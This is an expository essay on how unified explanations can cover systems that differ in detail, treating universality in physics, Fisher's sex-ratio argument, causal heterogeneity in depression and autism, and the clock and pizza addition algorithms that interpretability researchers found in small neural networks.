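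The algebra also indicates which features matter. The scores have to be independent, or the odd terms might not vanish, and their variance has to be finite. Sums of quantities that follow a power law with an exponent below 3 never approach a bell curve, because the variance is infinite and a single enormous value can outweigh all the others.

The analogy with magnets is limited because coin tosses and dice rolls are independent, whereas spins near a critical point influence one another and are correlated across the whole system. The spins' fixed point is therefore not a bell curve, and physicists usually have to approximate it because algebra this short isn't enough to find it. Coins and dice also need no adjustment equivalent to setting a magnet's temperature exactly right.

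### Batterman and Rice's two cases

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) use models that leave out nearly everything about the systems they represent to draw a general lesson about explanation. One of their examples is ordinary fluid flow, away from any critical point. Water, oil and air all obey the Navier–Stokes equations, which contain constants such as viscosity but nothing about molecules.

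The lattice gas automaton models a fluid as particles on a hexagonal grid. Each particle moves one step at a time in one of six directions, and when particles collide with a total momentum of zero, their directions turn by 60 degrees. Real molecules don't move like this, but the average over thousands of particles and steps closely resembles real flow. In a pipe, for instance, the fluid's momentum is greatest in the middle and falls off towards the walls along a parabola.

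The model and the real fluids share three features. Particles affect only their neighbours (*locality*), collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (*conservation*), and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction (*symmetry*). Many philosophers would say that the model explains the flow because it represents these features accurately. Batterman and Rice disagree. They hold that it explains because of a demonstration that the other details are irrelevant, and that such a demonstration has to answer three questions:

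- Why does the behaviour require these shared features?
- Why do the remaining details, which differ from system to system, make no difference?
- Why do such different systems have these features in common?

They think the renormalisation group answers the question about the remaining details by eliminating them, and answers the other two as a by-product.

Their second example is Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Biologists wanted to know why so many species produce about as many males as females, even when one male could mate with many females. Fisher's argument depends on every child having one father and one mother. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 160 young. Males then average eight young each and females two, so parents who tend to have sons will have more grandchildren. Genes for having sons spread until males are no longer scarce. If females are scarce, the same reasoning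 favours daughters, so the ratio is stable only when the two sexes are equally common.

This assumes that sons and daughters cost the same to raise. More generally, males and females as groups contribute equally to the next generation, so spending on either sex brings the same return only when parents as a whole spend equal amounts on both. If a son costs *C*M and a daughter *C*F, the proportion of males settles at

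*C*F / (*C*M + *C*F)

If sons cost twice as much, a third of the young will be male.

Fisher's argument shows why some details are irrelevant. If three of the 20 males father all 160 young, the average for a male is still eight, so a few males can monopolise mating without changing the result. Unlike the renormalisation group, though, the argument does not average over blocks. Povich points out that Batterman and Rice do not say what mathematical method would replace the renormalisation group in biology. For the sex ratio, a few lines of ordinary reasoning may be enough.

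### Lange's objections and McKenna's defence

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that the account gets the direction of explanation wrong. The lattice model and water belong to the same universality class. If that is why the model explains how water flows, then water should also explain how the model behaves. But scientists never explain a simple model by pointing to a complex real system.

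McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that this objection misidentifies what is being explained. Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern that occurs in many systems, and neither the model nor the water explains the other. This answers the objection but changes what does the explaining. In McKenna's version, the lattice model is one more instance of the pattern, and the explanation is the mathematical argument that assigns systems to the class. The model is useful because it is easy to run on a computer, and because its success despite many false details prompts people to ask why the pattern is so widespread.

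Lange also argues that the account turns into the kind it was supposed to replace, since all the members of a class have in common that they reach the same fixed point. McKenna accepts that this can be called a common feature, but denies that it plays the role that common features play in the rival accounts. In those accounts, a model explains because it represents the relevant features accurately, and we cannot tell what a model has to represent accurately just from knowing that it reaches a certain fixed point.

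The coins and dice suggest that each side has part of the answer. Sums of coin tosses and of dice rolls both approach a bell curve, but citing that as the shared feature only restates the pattern. The tosses and rolls are also independent and have finite spread, which one can check without adding up any scores. These features explain the pattern, but only together with the algebra that shows why they lead to a bell curve. An explanation of universality therefore seems to need both shared features and a derivation.

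Lange also objects to the three questions themselves, on the grounds that one can explain a fluid's behaviour by its symmetry without explaining why it is symmetrical. McKenna answers that until someone answers them, the lattice model's resemblance to water might be a coincidence, and engineers would not know how far to rely on it. That is a good reason to ask why the other details make no difference, but a weaker reason to ask why water has the same symmetry as air, since one can measure the symmetry and use the result.

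### Showing that details are irrelevant and showing why

Povich doubts that the renormalisation group can answer the three questions by itself, because he thinks it shows *that* the details are irrelevant but not *why*. He draws an analogy with the cerebellum. This part of the brain contains more nerve cells than the cerebral cortex but appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, and someone could know that without knowing why.

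The comparison works for an experiment in which removing a part changes nothing, but less well for a calculation. The formula for *K* shows why coins and dice end up alike, not only that they do, because pairing independent scores halves whatever difference there was. Povich concedes in a footnote that the distinction looks blurry for the lattice model.

His point about shared features is stronger. The renormalisation group does not explain why water has the symmetry that the flow equations require while liquid crystals lack it. Liquid crystal molecules are often rod-shaped, so some directions differ from others, and we learn this by studying liquid crystals. Similarly, no general method explains why sons and daughters take equal parental resources to raise in sheep and mule deer but not in bees.

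Povich then argues that nobody needs to answer all three questions. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. Explaining why colour has no effect on rolling would take some physics, and there may be no good answer to why a tomato and a bowling ball are both round, but the explanation is satisfactory without answering either question. Like Lange, he adds that if every feature in an explanation needed its own explanation, there would always be more to explain.

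The example is persuasive partly because everyone knows that colour has no effect on rolling. Few people would guess that the shape of a molecule has no effect on how density changes near a critical point, and physicists had no grounds for assuming it before they did the calculation. The more doubt there is about whether the details matter, the more an explanation may need to demonstrate that they don't.

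On Povich's account, a model explains a phenomenon by representing what it depends on, which shows how the phenomenon would have differed if those factors had been different. For example, the sex ratio would not be one to one if sons took more resources to raise than daughters. These dependences need not be causal, and the renormalisation group is a way of discovering them. Povich thinks Batterman and Rice are probably right that mechanistic accounts cannot capture their examples, so his disagreement with them does not imply that the examples share a mechanism.

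### Whether the explanation is causal

Other philosophers have argued that an explanation stops being causal once one removes the irrelevant causal details. Sullivan thinks they have not made their case. She starts from the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger's definition of noncausal explanation and adds conditions until it excludes ordinary causal explanations that merely contain mathematics. In the final version, an explanation is noncausal only if it succeeds mainly because of a noncausal element that has no "causal-tether", meaning that the element does not represent causal information about the phenomenon.

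In her first example, a father cannot divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by 3. This would be true under any laws of nature, and it does not depend on the structure of strawberries. In her second example, someone calculates the result of a collision between billiard balls. This also uses mathematics, but the calculation represents how one ball's motion affects the other's.

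Sullivan aims to shift the burden of proof and does not defend a particular causal interpretation of the renormalisation group. Such an interpretation is possible because the calculation starts from interactions between neighbouring particles and from a temperature that experimenters can change. Even the number of dimensions, which sounds purely mathematical, is partly under their control. They can grow a magnetic film thin enough to behave as if it were two-dimensional.

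An explanation could be causal without identifying a common mechanism. Explaining why fluids and magnets share a value of β requires the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, which are neither parts nor activities. A mechanist might propose a very abstract shared mechanism, in which many units each influence their neighbours, but this also fits magnets whose spins can point in any direction, and they have a different exponent. The units differ too, since "up" is the direction of an atom's spin in a magnet and a region with many molecules in a fluid. Strevens's requirement of cohesion would count against treating these as one kind of causal process. The explanation still covers all these systems without being a list, because it starts from features that they all have.

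### Flocks, sandpiles and growing clusters

Rice's *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* (2022) extends the argument to *active matter*, which consists of units that use stored energy to move themselves, such as birds, fish and bacteria. In the best-known model, which Tamás Vicsek and colleagues introduced in 1995, particles move across a plane at a constant speed and follow one rule: at each step, every particle takes the average direction of its neighbours, with a random error. When the errors are small, sparse particles form groups that travel in different directions, while dense particles all end up moving the same way, although nothing in the rule favours that direction.

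Researchers have found that many changes to the model do not affect its large-scale behaviour. The particles can get their energy from any source, and each can follow either all the neighbours within a certain distance or a fixed number of them. Rice lists the features that do matter: the group settles on one direction although none was favoured at the start, the units propel themselves and align with their neighbours, and their number stays constant.

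Rice concludes that these systems share no causal or mechanical pattern, at any scale, that would be enough to explain the behaviour. Suppose one system shows a pattern because of features A and B, another because of C and D, and a third because of E and F. A philosopher who expects a common mechanism will look for what these six features have in common. Rice thinks there may be nothing useful to find, because two further features of each system as a whole, G and H, may explain why the pattern appears in all three.

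This is possible in principle, but flocking is a doubtful example. The description "each unit moves itself and turns towards the average direction of its neighbours" specifies parts, activities and organisation. An observer could film individual birds or bacteria and check whether they do this without knowing whether they ever form a flock, so the description passes the test that "whatever selects" failed. Rice replies, in effect, that birds and bacteria align by different means, but any mechanism schema that leaves out how its parts work allows for such differences. Flocks seem closer to sharing a mechanism than fluids and magnets do.

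Rice's other main example is a model of a sandpile. Grains land one at a time at random places on a grid, and a place with too many grains, or too steep a slope, sheds some onto its neighbours, which may then shed grains too. The sizes of the resulting avalanches follow a power law. Modellers have applied the idea to earthquakes, extinctions and forest fires, and have identified three conditions for this behaviour: thresholds, intermittent avalanches, and a slow build-up followed by a fast release. They still disagree about whether these conditions are sufficient.

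The evidence that real systems belong to the same class as the sandpile is much weaker than the evidence for fluids and magnets. Rice proposes to decide membership by whether the exponents are similar. But if a forest belongs to a class only because its exponent matches, its membership cannot explain the match. Matching exponents can also mislead. Researchers thought that the original sandpile and a version with random toppling belonged to one class, until they compared more exponents and found differences. They made those comparisons in simulations, where they could measure far more exponents than a record of real forest fires provides. Rice agrees that scientists have exaggerated how widespread sandpile-like behaviour is.

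An earlier paper, *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* (Rice 2020), makes a more modest claim. It separates explaining universality from using it to justify a model. Rice's example is the Eden model of growth, which starts from one occupied square on a grid and repeatedly fills a random empty square next to an occupied one. Its cells never die, move or specialise, yet researchers have used it to study epidemics, forest fires and the growth of towns. Rice argues that they may do so if the model and the real system belong to the same universality class, even if nobody can explain why the class exists. Good evidence that they belong to the same class can justify applying the model's conclusions to the real system, but it does not explain why the details the model leaves out are irrelevant.

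### What one has to show before calling differences irrelevant

Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on what is being explained. The forces between water molecules have no effect on the critical exponent β, but they largely determine the temperature at which the critical point occurs. Anyone who claims that differences between systems do not matter therefore has to specify which quantity they do not affect, and for which systems.

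The claim then needs an argument that the quantity stays the same when the details vary within that range, and the argument must not assume this result. The calculation for coins and dice provides such an argument by deriving the bell curve from independence and finite spread. Even a large collection of similar curves does not provide one, so the many power laws in nature and society are not yet a case of universality in the physicists' sense.

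A good argument also lets us predict exceptions. The theory of critical points implies that thin films will have different exponents from solid blocks, and they do. Fisher's model has exceptions too, partly because it assumes random mating, as *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* (Sober 2000) points out. In some wasps, brothers mate mainly with their own sisters, so additional sons only compete with each other and mothers do better with mostly daughters. Discover magazine describes another exception, identified by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, in which the model fails for sex-linked genes in the sex that has two different sex chromosomes. A gene on a male's Y chromosome passes only to his sons, so it can spread by making him father only sons, even when males are already common. *Models of sex ratio evolution* (Seger and Stubblefield) treats the advantage of the rarer sex as the fundamental principle,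 and ecological and genetic circumstances as factors that may alter the details. Who mates with whom and which chromosome carries a gene are therefore irrelevant in many species but matter in others.

Evidence other than the behaviour itself must also show that a real system meets the conditions. A biologist can estimate the resources needed to raise a son or a daughter by measuring how much food each receives, and a physicist can check whether a liquid's molecules favour a direction.

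Finally, the system has to be large enough for the differences to become negligible. The sums of a thousand die rolls and of a thousand coin flips have distributions with almost exactly the same shape. With only two die rolls, the distribution of totals is a triangle that peaks at 7, and any explanation of that triangle has to include the fact that a die has six equally likely faces.

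## Depression and autism: one diagnosis, many causes

Psychiatrists group most patients by the symptoms they hope to explain. Unlike physicists studying liquids, they seldom have independent evidence of what their cases have in common. General paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain, is an exception. It causes delusions, dementia and paralysis, and was common in nineteenth-century asylums. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of paresis.

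Paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. Syphilis therefore passes one of Krickel's tests, because it is the most common cause of paresis (in fact the only one), and fails the other, because paresis is not its most common result. The philosopher Michael Scriven used this example in 1959 to argue that a cause can explain an event that nobody could have predicted from it. Paresis has a unified explanation, even though that explanation doesn't show why only some infected people develop it.

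### Two patients with depression

Diagnostic manuals define most psychiatric disorders by lists of symptoms. For a diagnosis of major depression, as *Modeling brain, symptom, and behavior in the winds of change* explains, a patient must have at least five symptoms out of nine. One of the five has to be low mood or loss of interest. Two patients could qualify as follows:

- Patient A has low mood, a poor appetite, insomnia, agitation and fatigue.
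- Patient B has lost interest in things, sleeps too much, feels worthless, cannot concentrate and thinks about suicide.

Each patient has at least five of the nine symptoms, so any two patients must share at least one. A and B share only "insomnia or sleeping too much", which the manual counts as a single symptom, so in ordinary terms they have nothing in common. Nearly all the nine symptoms are compounds like this one. According to the British Psychological Society's *Depression*, they contain about 20 distinct symptoms.

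Even if each compound symptom counts as one, a patient can meet the criteria for depression with 227 different combinations of symptoms. There are 256 combinations of five or more symptoms out of nine, but 29 of them include neither low mood nor loss of interest, and a diagnosis requires at least one of the two.

Eiko Fried and Randolph Nesse counted the combinations that occur in practice. Among 3,703 depressed outpatients from STAR*D, a large American treatment trial, they found 1,030 different symptom profiles. The number can exceed 227 because the patients' questionnaire listed separately some problems that the manual combines. Only 1.8 per cent of patients had the most common profile, and 501 profiles belonged to one patient each. Fried and Nesse concluded that depression is not a consistent syndrome. But they recorded each symptom only as present or absent, so a small difference in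 severity could put two similar patients in different profiles.

*The many faces of mental disorders*, from the National Elf Service, describes a later study by Spiller and colleagues that makes depression look more uniform. They examined 46,259 people with depression, mostly American veterans, using a questionnaire with only nine items. They found 222 combinations of symptoms, but the ten most common accounted for 55.4 per cent of the patients. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a coarser questionnaire merges profiles that a finer one separates. Uneven frequencies are also weak evidence that depression is one condition. If insomnia is common and agitation rare, combinations with insomnia will outnumber those with agitation even if the two symptoms are unrelated.

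Diagnoses also separate people poorly by their overall symptoms. *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria* compares 107,349 people on a broad range of symptoms. The profiles of people with the same diagnosis differed by 40.5 per cent on average, and those of people with different diagnoses by 41.8 per cent. A diagnosis depends on only a few of these symptoms, so some of the similarity between the two figures is unsurprising.

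### What symptoms reveal about causes

A disease is *causally heterogeneous* if its causes differ from patient to patient. Needing several causes at once does not make a disease heterogeneous. If every case of depression required both an inherited vulnerability and a stressful event, depression would have the same two causes in every patient.

Varied symptoms do not show that a disorder has many causes. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* gives the example of multiple sclerosis, which can begin with loss of vision in one patient and bladder trouble in another. In both patients, immune cells destroy the insulation around nerve fibres, and the symptoms depend on which nerves they attack.

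A coherent syndrome can have different causes. Williams and Bowler (2014), in *Autism spectrum disorder*, point out that "diabetes" originally meant excessive urination, which forms a coherent syndrome together with great thirst. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes too little insulin, while in type 2 the body resists it. Diabetes insipidus has the same two symptoms but involves the kidneys' handling of water and has nothing to do with insulin.

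Fried and Nesse's symptom profiles therefore suggest that depression has many causes, but do not confirm it. Stronger evidence would have to come from the causes themselves, and researchers have some evidence of this kind for autism.

### Three traits in autism

Clinicians used to diagnose autism only in people who had difficulties with social interaction, communication, and flexibility, as in repetitive behaviour and narrow interests. The current diagnostic manual merges the first two. In *Time to give up on a single explanation for autism*, Happé, Ronald and Plomin (2006) argued that no single genetic or cognitive cause will explain all three kinds of difficulty.

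Happé and her colleagues proposed that the three traits of autism have largely separate causes, even within one person. Happé and Ronald (2008), in *The ‘Fractionable Autism Triad’*, note that researchers already accepted that causes differ between people, but assumed that in each person one cause was behind all three traits. If Happé and her colleagues are right, a full account of autism in even one child would need several mechanisms.

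Their evidence came from more than 3,000 pairs of twins in the general population, assessed between the ages of seven and nine. Social and communication difficulties correlated at only 0.2 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Communication difficulties and inflexibility correlated at 0.3 to 0.4, and social difficulties and inflexibility at 0.1 to 0.3.

Happé and Ronald also report how often extreme difficulties occurred together. They counted a child as extreme in an area if the child's score was in the worst 5 per cent. The table compares these frequencies with those expected if the three areas were independent.

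| Areas with extreme difficulties | Children | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,944 | 5,836 |
| One | 680 | 921 |
| Two | 135 | 49 |
| All three | 48 | 1 |

Of the 863 children with extreme difficulty in at least one of the three areas, 79 per cent had it in only one, so the traits are separable. But 48 children had extreme difficulty in all three, when about one would be expected by chance, so something still links the traits.

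To find out whether the same genes affect two traits, researchers compare identical twins, who share almost all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the DNA that varies between people. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

1. Suppose social scores correlate at 0.70 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives an estimate of how much of the variation is genetic, in this case 70 per cent. Suppose inflexibility gives the same figures.
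2. Now correlate one twin's social score with the *other* twin's inflexibility. Suppose the result is 0.22 for identical twins and 0.11 for fraternal ones. Doubling this difference gives 0.22, the part of the link between the traits that is genetic.
3. Dividing 0.22 by 0.70 gives a *genetic correlation* of about 0.31. It would be 1 if the same genetic influences acted on both traits, and 0 if their genetic influences were unrelated.

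For children with extreme scores, the genetic correlations were 0.32 between social difficulties and inflexibility, 0.53 between social and communication difficulties, and 0.57 between communication difficulties and inflexibility. Some genetic influences are shared, but many affect only one trait. The Transmitter's *Twin study suggests autism traits inherited independently* describes a later twin study that supported these results. However, a smaller study of families with several autistic children estimated a much higher genetic correlation, 0.92, between social motivation and range of interests, though its estimates were unstable.

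The psychological evidence is less precise. Williams and Bowler discuss a review by Victoria Brunsdon and Happé, who found that trouble working out what other people think contributes to the social traits, and trouble planning and controlling actions contributes to the repetitive ones. Williams and Bowler caution that tests of either ability also measure other things, such as verbal intelligence, and that people can learn to pass them despite the underlying difficulty.

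Happé and her colleagues still had to explain why the three traits occur together so often. Mind Hacks' *Time to give up on a single explanation for autism* (2006) quotes their answer that a minority of genes affect more than one trait, that difficulties in different areas may make each other worse, and that a child with several difficulties has fewer ways to compensate for any one of them.

How separate the traits look depends partly on how researchers measure them. Williams and Bowler discuss one study that found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between social-communication difficulties and repetitive behaviour, and another that found 0.43 and 0.44. The high correlations came from a questionnaire with few questions about repetitive behaviour. The low correlations in the twin studies may also be misleading, because a short questionnaire may miss the particular quality of autistic behaviour in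 children without a diagnosis.

### Four classes of autistic children

Happé and her colleagues divided autism by trait, whereas *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs* (Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues, 2025) grouped autistic children by their whole pattern of traits. The study covered 5,392 children and used answers about 239 features, including repetitive behaviour, anxiety and the age of first words.

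Their statistical method, a *mixture model*, assumes that each child belongs to one of several hidden classes, and that each class has its own typical pattern of answers. A computer searches for the patterns that make the actual answers most probable, then calculates each child's chance of belonging to each class. The researchers had to choose the number of classes, and settled on four. They compared the children's genes only afterwards.

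| Class | Share | Compared with other autistic children | Genetic pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social/behavioral | 37% | More social difficulty, repetitive behaviour, anxiety and attention problems, but no developmental delay | Common variants linked to ADHD and depression; damaging new mutations in genes most active after birth |
| Moderate challenges | 34% | Fewer difficulties of every kind | Damaging new mutations in genes under weaker evolutionary constraint |
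| Mixed ASD with developmental delay | 19% | More developmental delay, with a mixture of other traits | Rare inherited variants as well as new mutations, often in genes most active before birth |
| Broadly affected | 10% | More difficulties of every kind | The most damaging new mutations |

The same four patterns appeared in a separate group of 861 autistic children whom clinicians had assessed. The model had no genetic data, so the genetic differences add evidence beyond the questionnaires. Children with developmental delay tended to have mutations in genes that are active early, which is at least a plausible connection.

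It is less clear that the classes are four kinds of autism. Litman and colleagues chose four partly because clinicians found that number easiest to interpret, and a mixture model can divide even a smooth range of cases into classes. Two of the classes differ mainly in having fewer or more difficulties overall, which could be a difference of degree. Most of the data came from parents, and the analysis of mutations included only 145 children from the smallest class.

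The genetic patterns are averages, and they overlap. Children in all four classes had a higher number of damaging new mutations than non-autistic siblings. In the two largest classes, unusually many of the affected genes help organise chromatin, the packaging of DNA. None of the classes had a significantly raised score for the common variants associated with autism itself. Litman and colleagues describe the biological differences as hypotheses to test, and each class may still involve several mechanisms.

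### Splitting the diagnosis by cause

Some psychiatrists hope to divide depression into conditions with different causes and treatments, as physicians did with diabetes. Inflammation seems to contribute to depression in some patients. The National Elf Service lists trials that use blood markers, body weight and symptoms such as fatigue to identify these patients, then add an anti-inflammatory treatment to their usual one.

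It is hard to decide how finely to divide a diagnosis. Researchers have linked hundreds of genes to autism, and a separate diagnosis for each would leave most groups too small to study. Older subtypes based on symptoms are not a better alternative. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* finds that, in the STAR*D data, patients within two established subtypes of depression are not significantly more alike than other depressed patients.

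Defenders of splitting can reply that a division is worth making only where it changes what a physician should do or expect. Patients might have inflammation for many different reasons and still respond to the same drug. The right division therefore depends partly on its purpose, as Craver argued about lumping and splitting generally, although whether the drug works does not. Dividing diabetes meets this standard because insulin is essential in type 1 and often unnecessary in type 2. Litman and colleagues leave to future research whether their four classes need different help.

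### Looking for a shared later stage

Even a complete set of subtypes would not explain why different causes lead to the same symptoms. Ross argues that in many diseases whose causes differ between patients, those causes converge on a final common pathway, such as the death of dopamine-releasing cells in Parkinson's disease.

Peter Hobson proposed a psychological stage of this kind for autism. As Williams and Bowler explain, he thinks autistic children are less able to identify with the attitudes other people express through their faces and bodies. He suggests that the ability itself is impaired in most autistic children. Children born blind, who are diagnosed with autism far more often than other children, may have the ability intact but lack the visual information needed to use it.

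A critic could object that "reduced ability to identify with others" nearly restates the social difficulties it is meant to explain, much as "whatever selects" nearly restates selection. This explanation also has no obvious connection with repetitive behaviour, and Brunsdon and Happé's review suggests that the social and repetitive traits have different psychological causes.

The blind children's autism presumably has a different origin, yet the same traits occur together. Williams and Bowler take this as evidence that the traits don't coincide by chance. It is some evidence that different causes converge, but it does not show that Hobson has identified the right stage. To show that, researchers would need to measure identification without relying on the behaviour used for the diagnosis, and find that this measure predicts both kinds of trait.

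### Symptoms that sustain one another

Psychiatrists have traditionally assumed that symptoms occur together because an underlying disease causes them all, as syphilis causes both the delusions and the paralysis of general paresis. According to the network theory, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom helped develop, symptoms occur together because they cause each other. For example, someone who sleeps badly becomes tired, the tiredness makes it hard to concentrate at work, the resulting problems cause worry, and the worry keeps the person awake.

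A toy model illustrates how symptoms could keep depression going by causing one another. Suppose there are four symptoms, and each appears on a given day if at least two of the four were present the day before. If a bad night causes insomnia alone, it is gone the next day. If a bereavement causes both insomnia and worry, all four symptoms appear the next day and remain after the grief has passed. Any other event that causes two symptoms has the same result. The same process can therefore maintain episodes that began with completely different causes.

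In *The Small World of Psychopathology* (2011), Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues built a network from the psychiatric manual by examining which symptoms its disorders share. About half of the symptoms were connected in a single network, most of them only a few steps apart. Disorders close together in the network also tended to occur together in patients, and simulations of depression and generalised anxiety reproduced statistics from the population.

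However, symptoms with a common cause would produce similar patterns. If inflammation causes both fatigue and poor sleep, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The network also came from the manual, so it partly reflects how psychiatrists chose to define disorders.

Network theorists reply that they can follow people over time. In many studies, participants rate their symptoms several times a day, and researchers check whether a rise in one symptom precedes a rise in another. *Modeling brain, symptom, and behavior in the winds of change* presents this pattern as strong evidence that symptoms interact. However, a common cause could also produce it by affecting sleep first and energy later. A more direct test would be to treat only the insomnia and see whether the other symptoms improve.

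If the theory is right, it gives depression some unity, but perhaps less than it seems to. "Symptoms that sustain one another" is more informative than a description that names only a role, because clinicians can identify insomnia or worry without knowing whether it sustains anything. But Patient A's network might link poor sleep and fatigue, while Patient B's links guilt and lost interest. The two networks would then be organised in the same way but made up of different symptoms.

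### Diseases as clusters held together by a mechanism

De Canson keeps the traditional view that a disease has an underlying mechanism, but does not require every patient to have the same symptoms. Following Boyd's theory of natural kinds, she treats a disease as a cluster of properties that one mechanism produces: symptoms, test results, response to treatment and likely course. Multiple sclerosis qualifies because the destruction of nerve insulation explains loss of vision, scars on brain scans and the benefit of drugs that dampen the immune system.

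De Canson defends only a conditional claim, that if diseases are natural kinds, they are kinds of this sort. She accepts that some diagnoses would then not be diseases. "Fever of unknown origin", for example, groups patients who share only a symptom. If depression and anxiety turn out not to match separate mechanisms, researchers have yet to identify the real psychiatric diseases. Patients diagnosed with depression or anxiety would still be ill, but the diagnosis would not identify their disease.

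Craver's point about convention poses the main problem for de Canson's account, since counting diseases by their mechanisms requires a way to count mechanisms. In relapsing multiple sclerosis the body repairs some of the damage between attacks, and in the primary progressive form it does not. Whether the two forms share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description includes. De Canson replies that medicine already works this way, because physicians speak of one disease or two depending on what they need to decide. She adds that they could not count heart disease and multiple sclerosis as one disease, because no mechanism underlies only those two.

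The reply is convincing for multiple sclerosis, where physicians know the mechanism and can see what each description leaves out. For depression, they do not know whether they are choosing between broad and detailed descriptions of one mechanism or between unrelated mechanisms.

Boyd's original theory also allowed the properties in a cluster to favour one another's presence without an underlying mechanism, a possibility de Canson mentions in a footnote and sets aside. Depression as the network theory describes it would fit this definition, so it could be a natural kind even if no single disease process caused its symptoms.

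### Diluted effects in treatment trials

Researchers usually test a treatment on people with a given diagnosis, whatever caused it. Suppose an anti-inflammatory drug lowers depression scores by 6 points more than a placebo in patients with inflammation, and does nothing for anyone else. If a quarter of the patients in a trial have inflammation, the average benefit is

0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 0 = 1.5 points

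The effect was large enough to matter to a patient, but is now small enough that a physician might dismiss it. It is also much harder to detect, because the number of patients a trial needs grows with the square of the factor by which the effect shrinks. If scores typically vary by 8 points between patients, a trial needs about 28 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point benefit, and about 450 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 1.5-point benefit.

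Mixing can also hide an effect completely. If the drug helps the inflamed quarter by 6 points and makes the rest worse by 2, the average is zero, and the trial appears to show that the drug does nothing.

Adding up symptoms causes a similar problem within each patient. Depression trials usually measure a total score, as if symptoms were interchangeable. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* (Fried, 2015) argues that they are not, and that researchers should study them separately. A drug that improves sleep but worsens concentration by the same amount would leave the total unchanged.

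A drug with a small average benefit of 1.5 points might help every patient by that amount, or the trial might have mixed different conditions, with the drug helping inflamed patients by 6 points and the others not at all. Researchers can tell which by testing the drug on patients with and without inflammation and comparing the results. A trial that admits only inflamed patients can show that the drug helps them, but not that inflammation is the reason to prescribe it.

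Different causes also need not weaken the effect of a treatment that acts on a problem they all lead to. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, relieves the symptoms of many people with Parkinson's disease, whether or not a known mutation started the damage.

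## Arithmetic in neural networks: one task, several algorithms

Researchers have described several ways in which artificial neural networks add, even though addition ought to be a good candidate for a task with the same mechanism in every network. They disagree about how different these ways are. Addition has an exact definition, unlike depression. Unlike psychiatrists studying a patient's brain, researchers can also record every number inside a network, alter any of them and repeat the same problem as often as they like.

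### Finding a circuit and testing it

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the signals it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network usually gives the right answers, but nobody specifies how it should reach them. Most language models are *transformers*, which consist mainly of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads copy information from one position in a text to another, and MLPs process the information at each position. Finally, the network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

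A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To find one for arithmetic, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used *activation patching*. They recorded a language model's internal activity on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They then ran the model on another, such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced the activity of one component with its activity from the first problem. If this made the correct answer, 158, less probable or the first problem's answer, 38, more probable, the component mattered. To test the whole circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with an average over many arithmetic problems. A circuit that still does as well as the full model has a *faithfulness* of 1.

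Interventions like these provide better evidence than reading information out of a network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Similarly, a researcher may be able to read a sum from a network's activity even where nothing later in the network depends on it.

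### Adding angles on a clock

In addition modulo *n*, one divides the sum by *n* and keeps only the remainder. Hours work this way with *n* = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues examined small transformers trained on such sums and concluded that they add angles. Other researchers later called this the *clock* algorithm. For 10 + 3 it works as follows:

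1. Place each number on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (cos 300°, sin 300°), or (0.5, −0.87). The number 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).
2. Find the coordinates of the combined angle. The cosine is cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*, which is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1, or 0.87. The sine is sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*, which is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.5.
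3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, so 1 gets the top score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

Step 2 multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Neurons that only add up weighted signals cannot easily do this, but attention can.

### Averaging points in a pizza

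Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In some of them they held attention constant, which removed the easy way to multiply. These networks still learned to add, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that they did it by averaging. Here is their *pizza* algorithm for 10 + 3 on the 12-hour circle:

1. Place the numbers on the circle as before.
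2. Average the two points. This gives (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at 15°, half the angle of the right answer.
3. Double the angle. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. For a point (*x*, *y*), it computes |*x*| − |*y*| and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2. The result here is (0.18, 0.09), at about 27°.
4. Score the possible answers as in the clock. The nearest number to 27° is again 1.

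Pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. The sum 5 + 8 also comes to 1, but the average of the two points is at 195°, directly opposite 15°. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the circle, which gave the algorithm its name.

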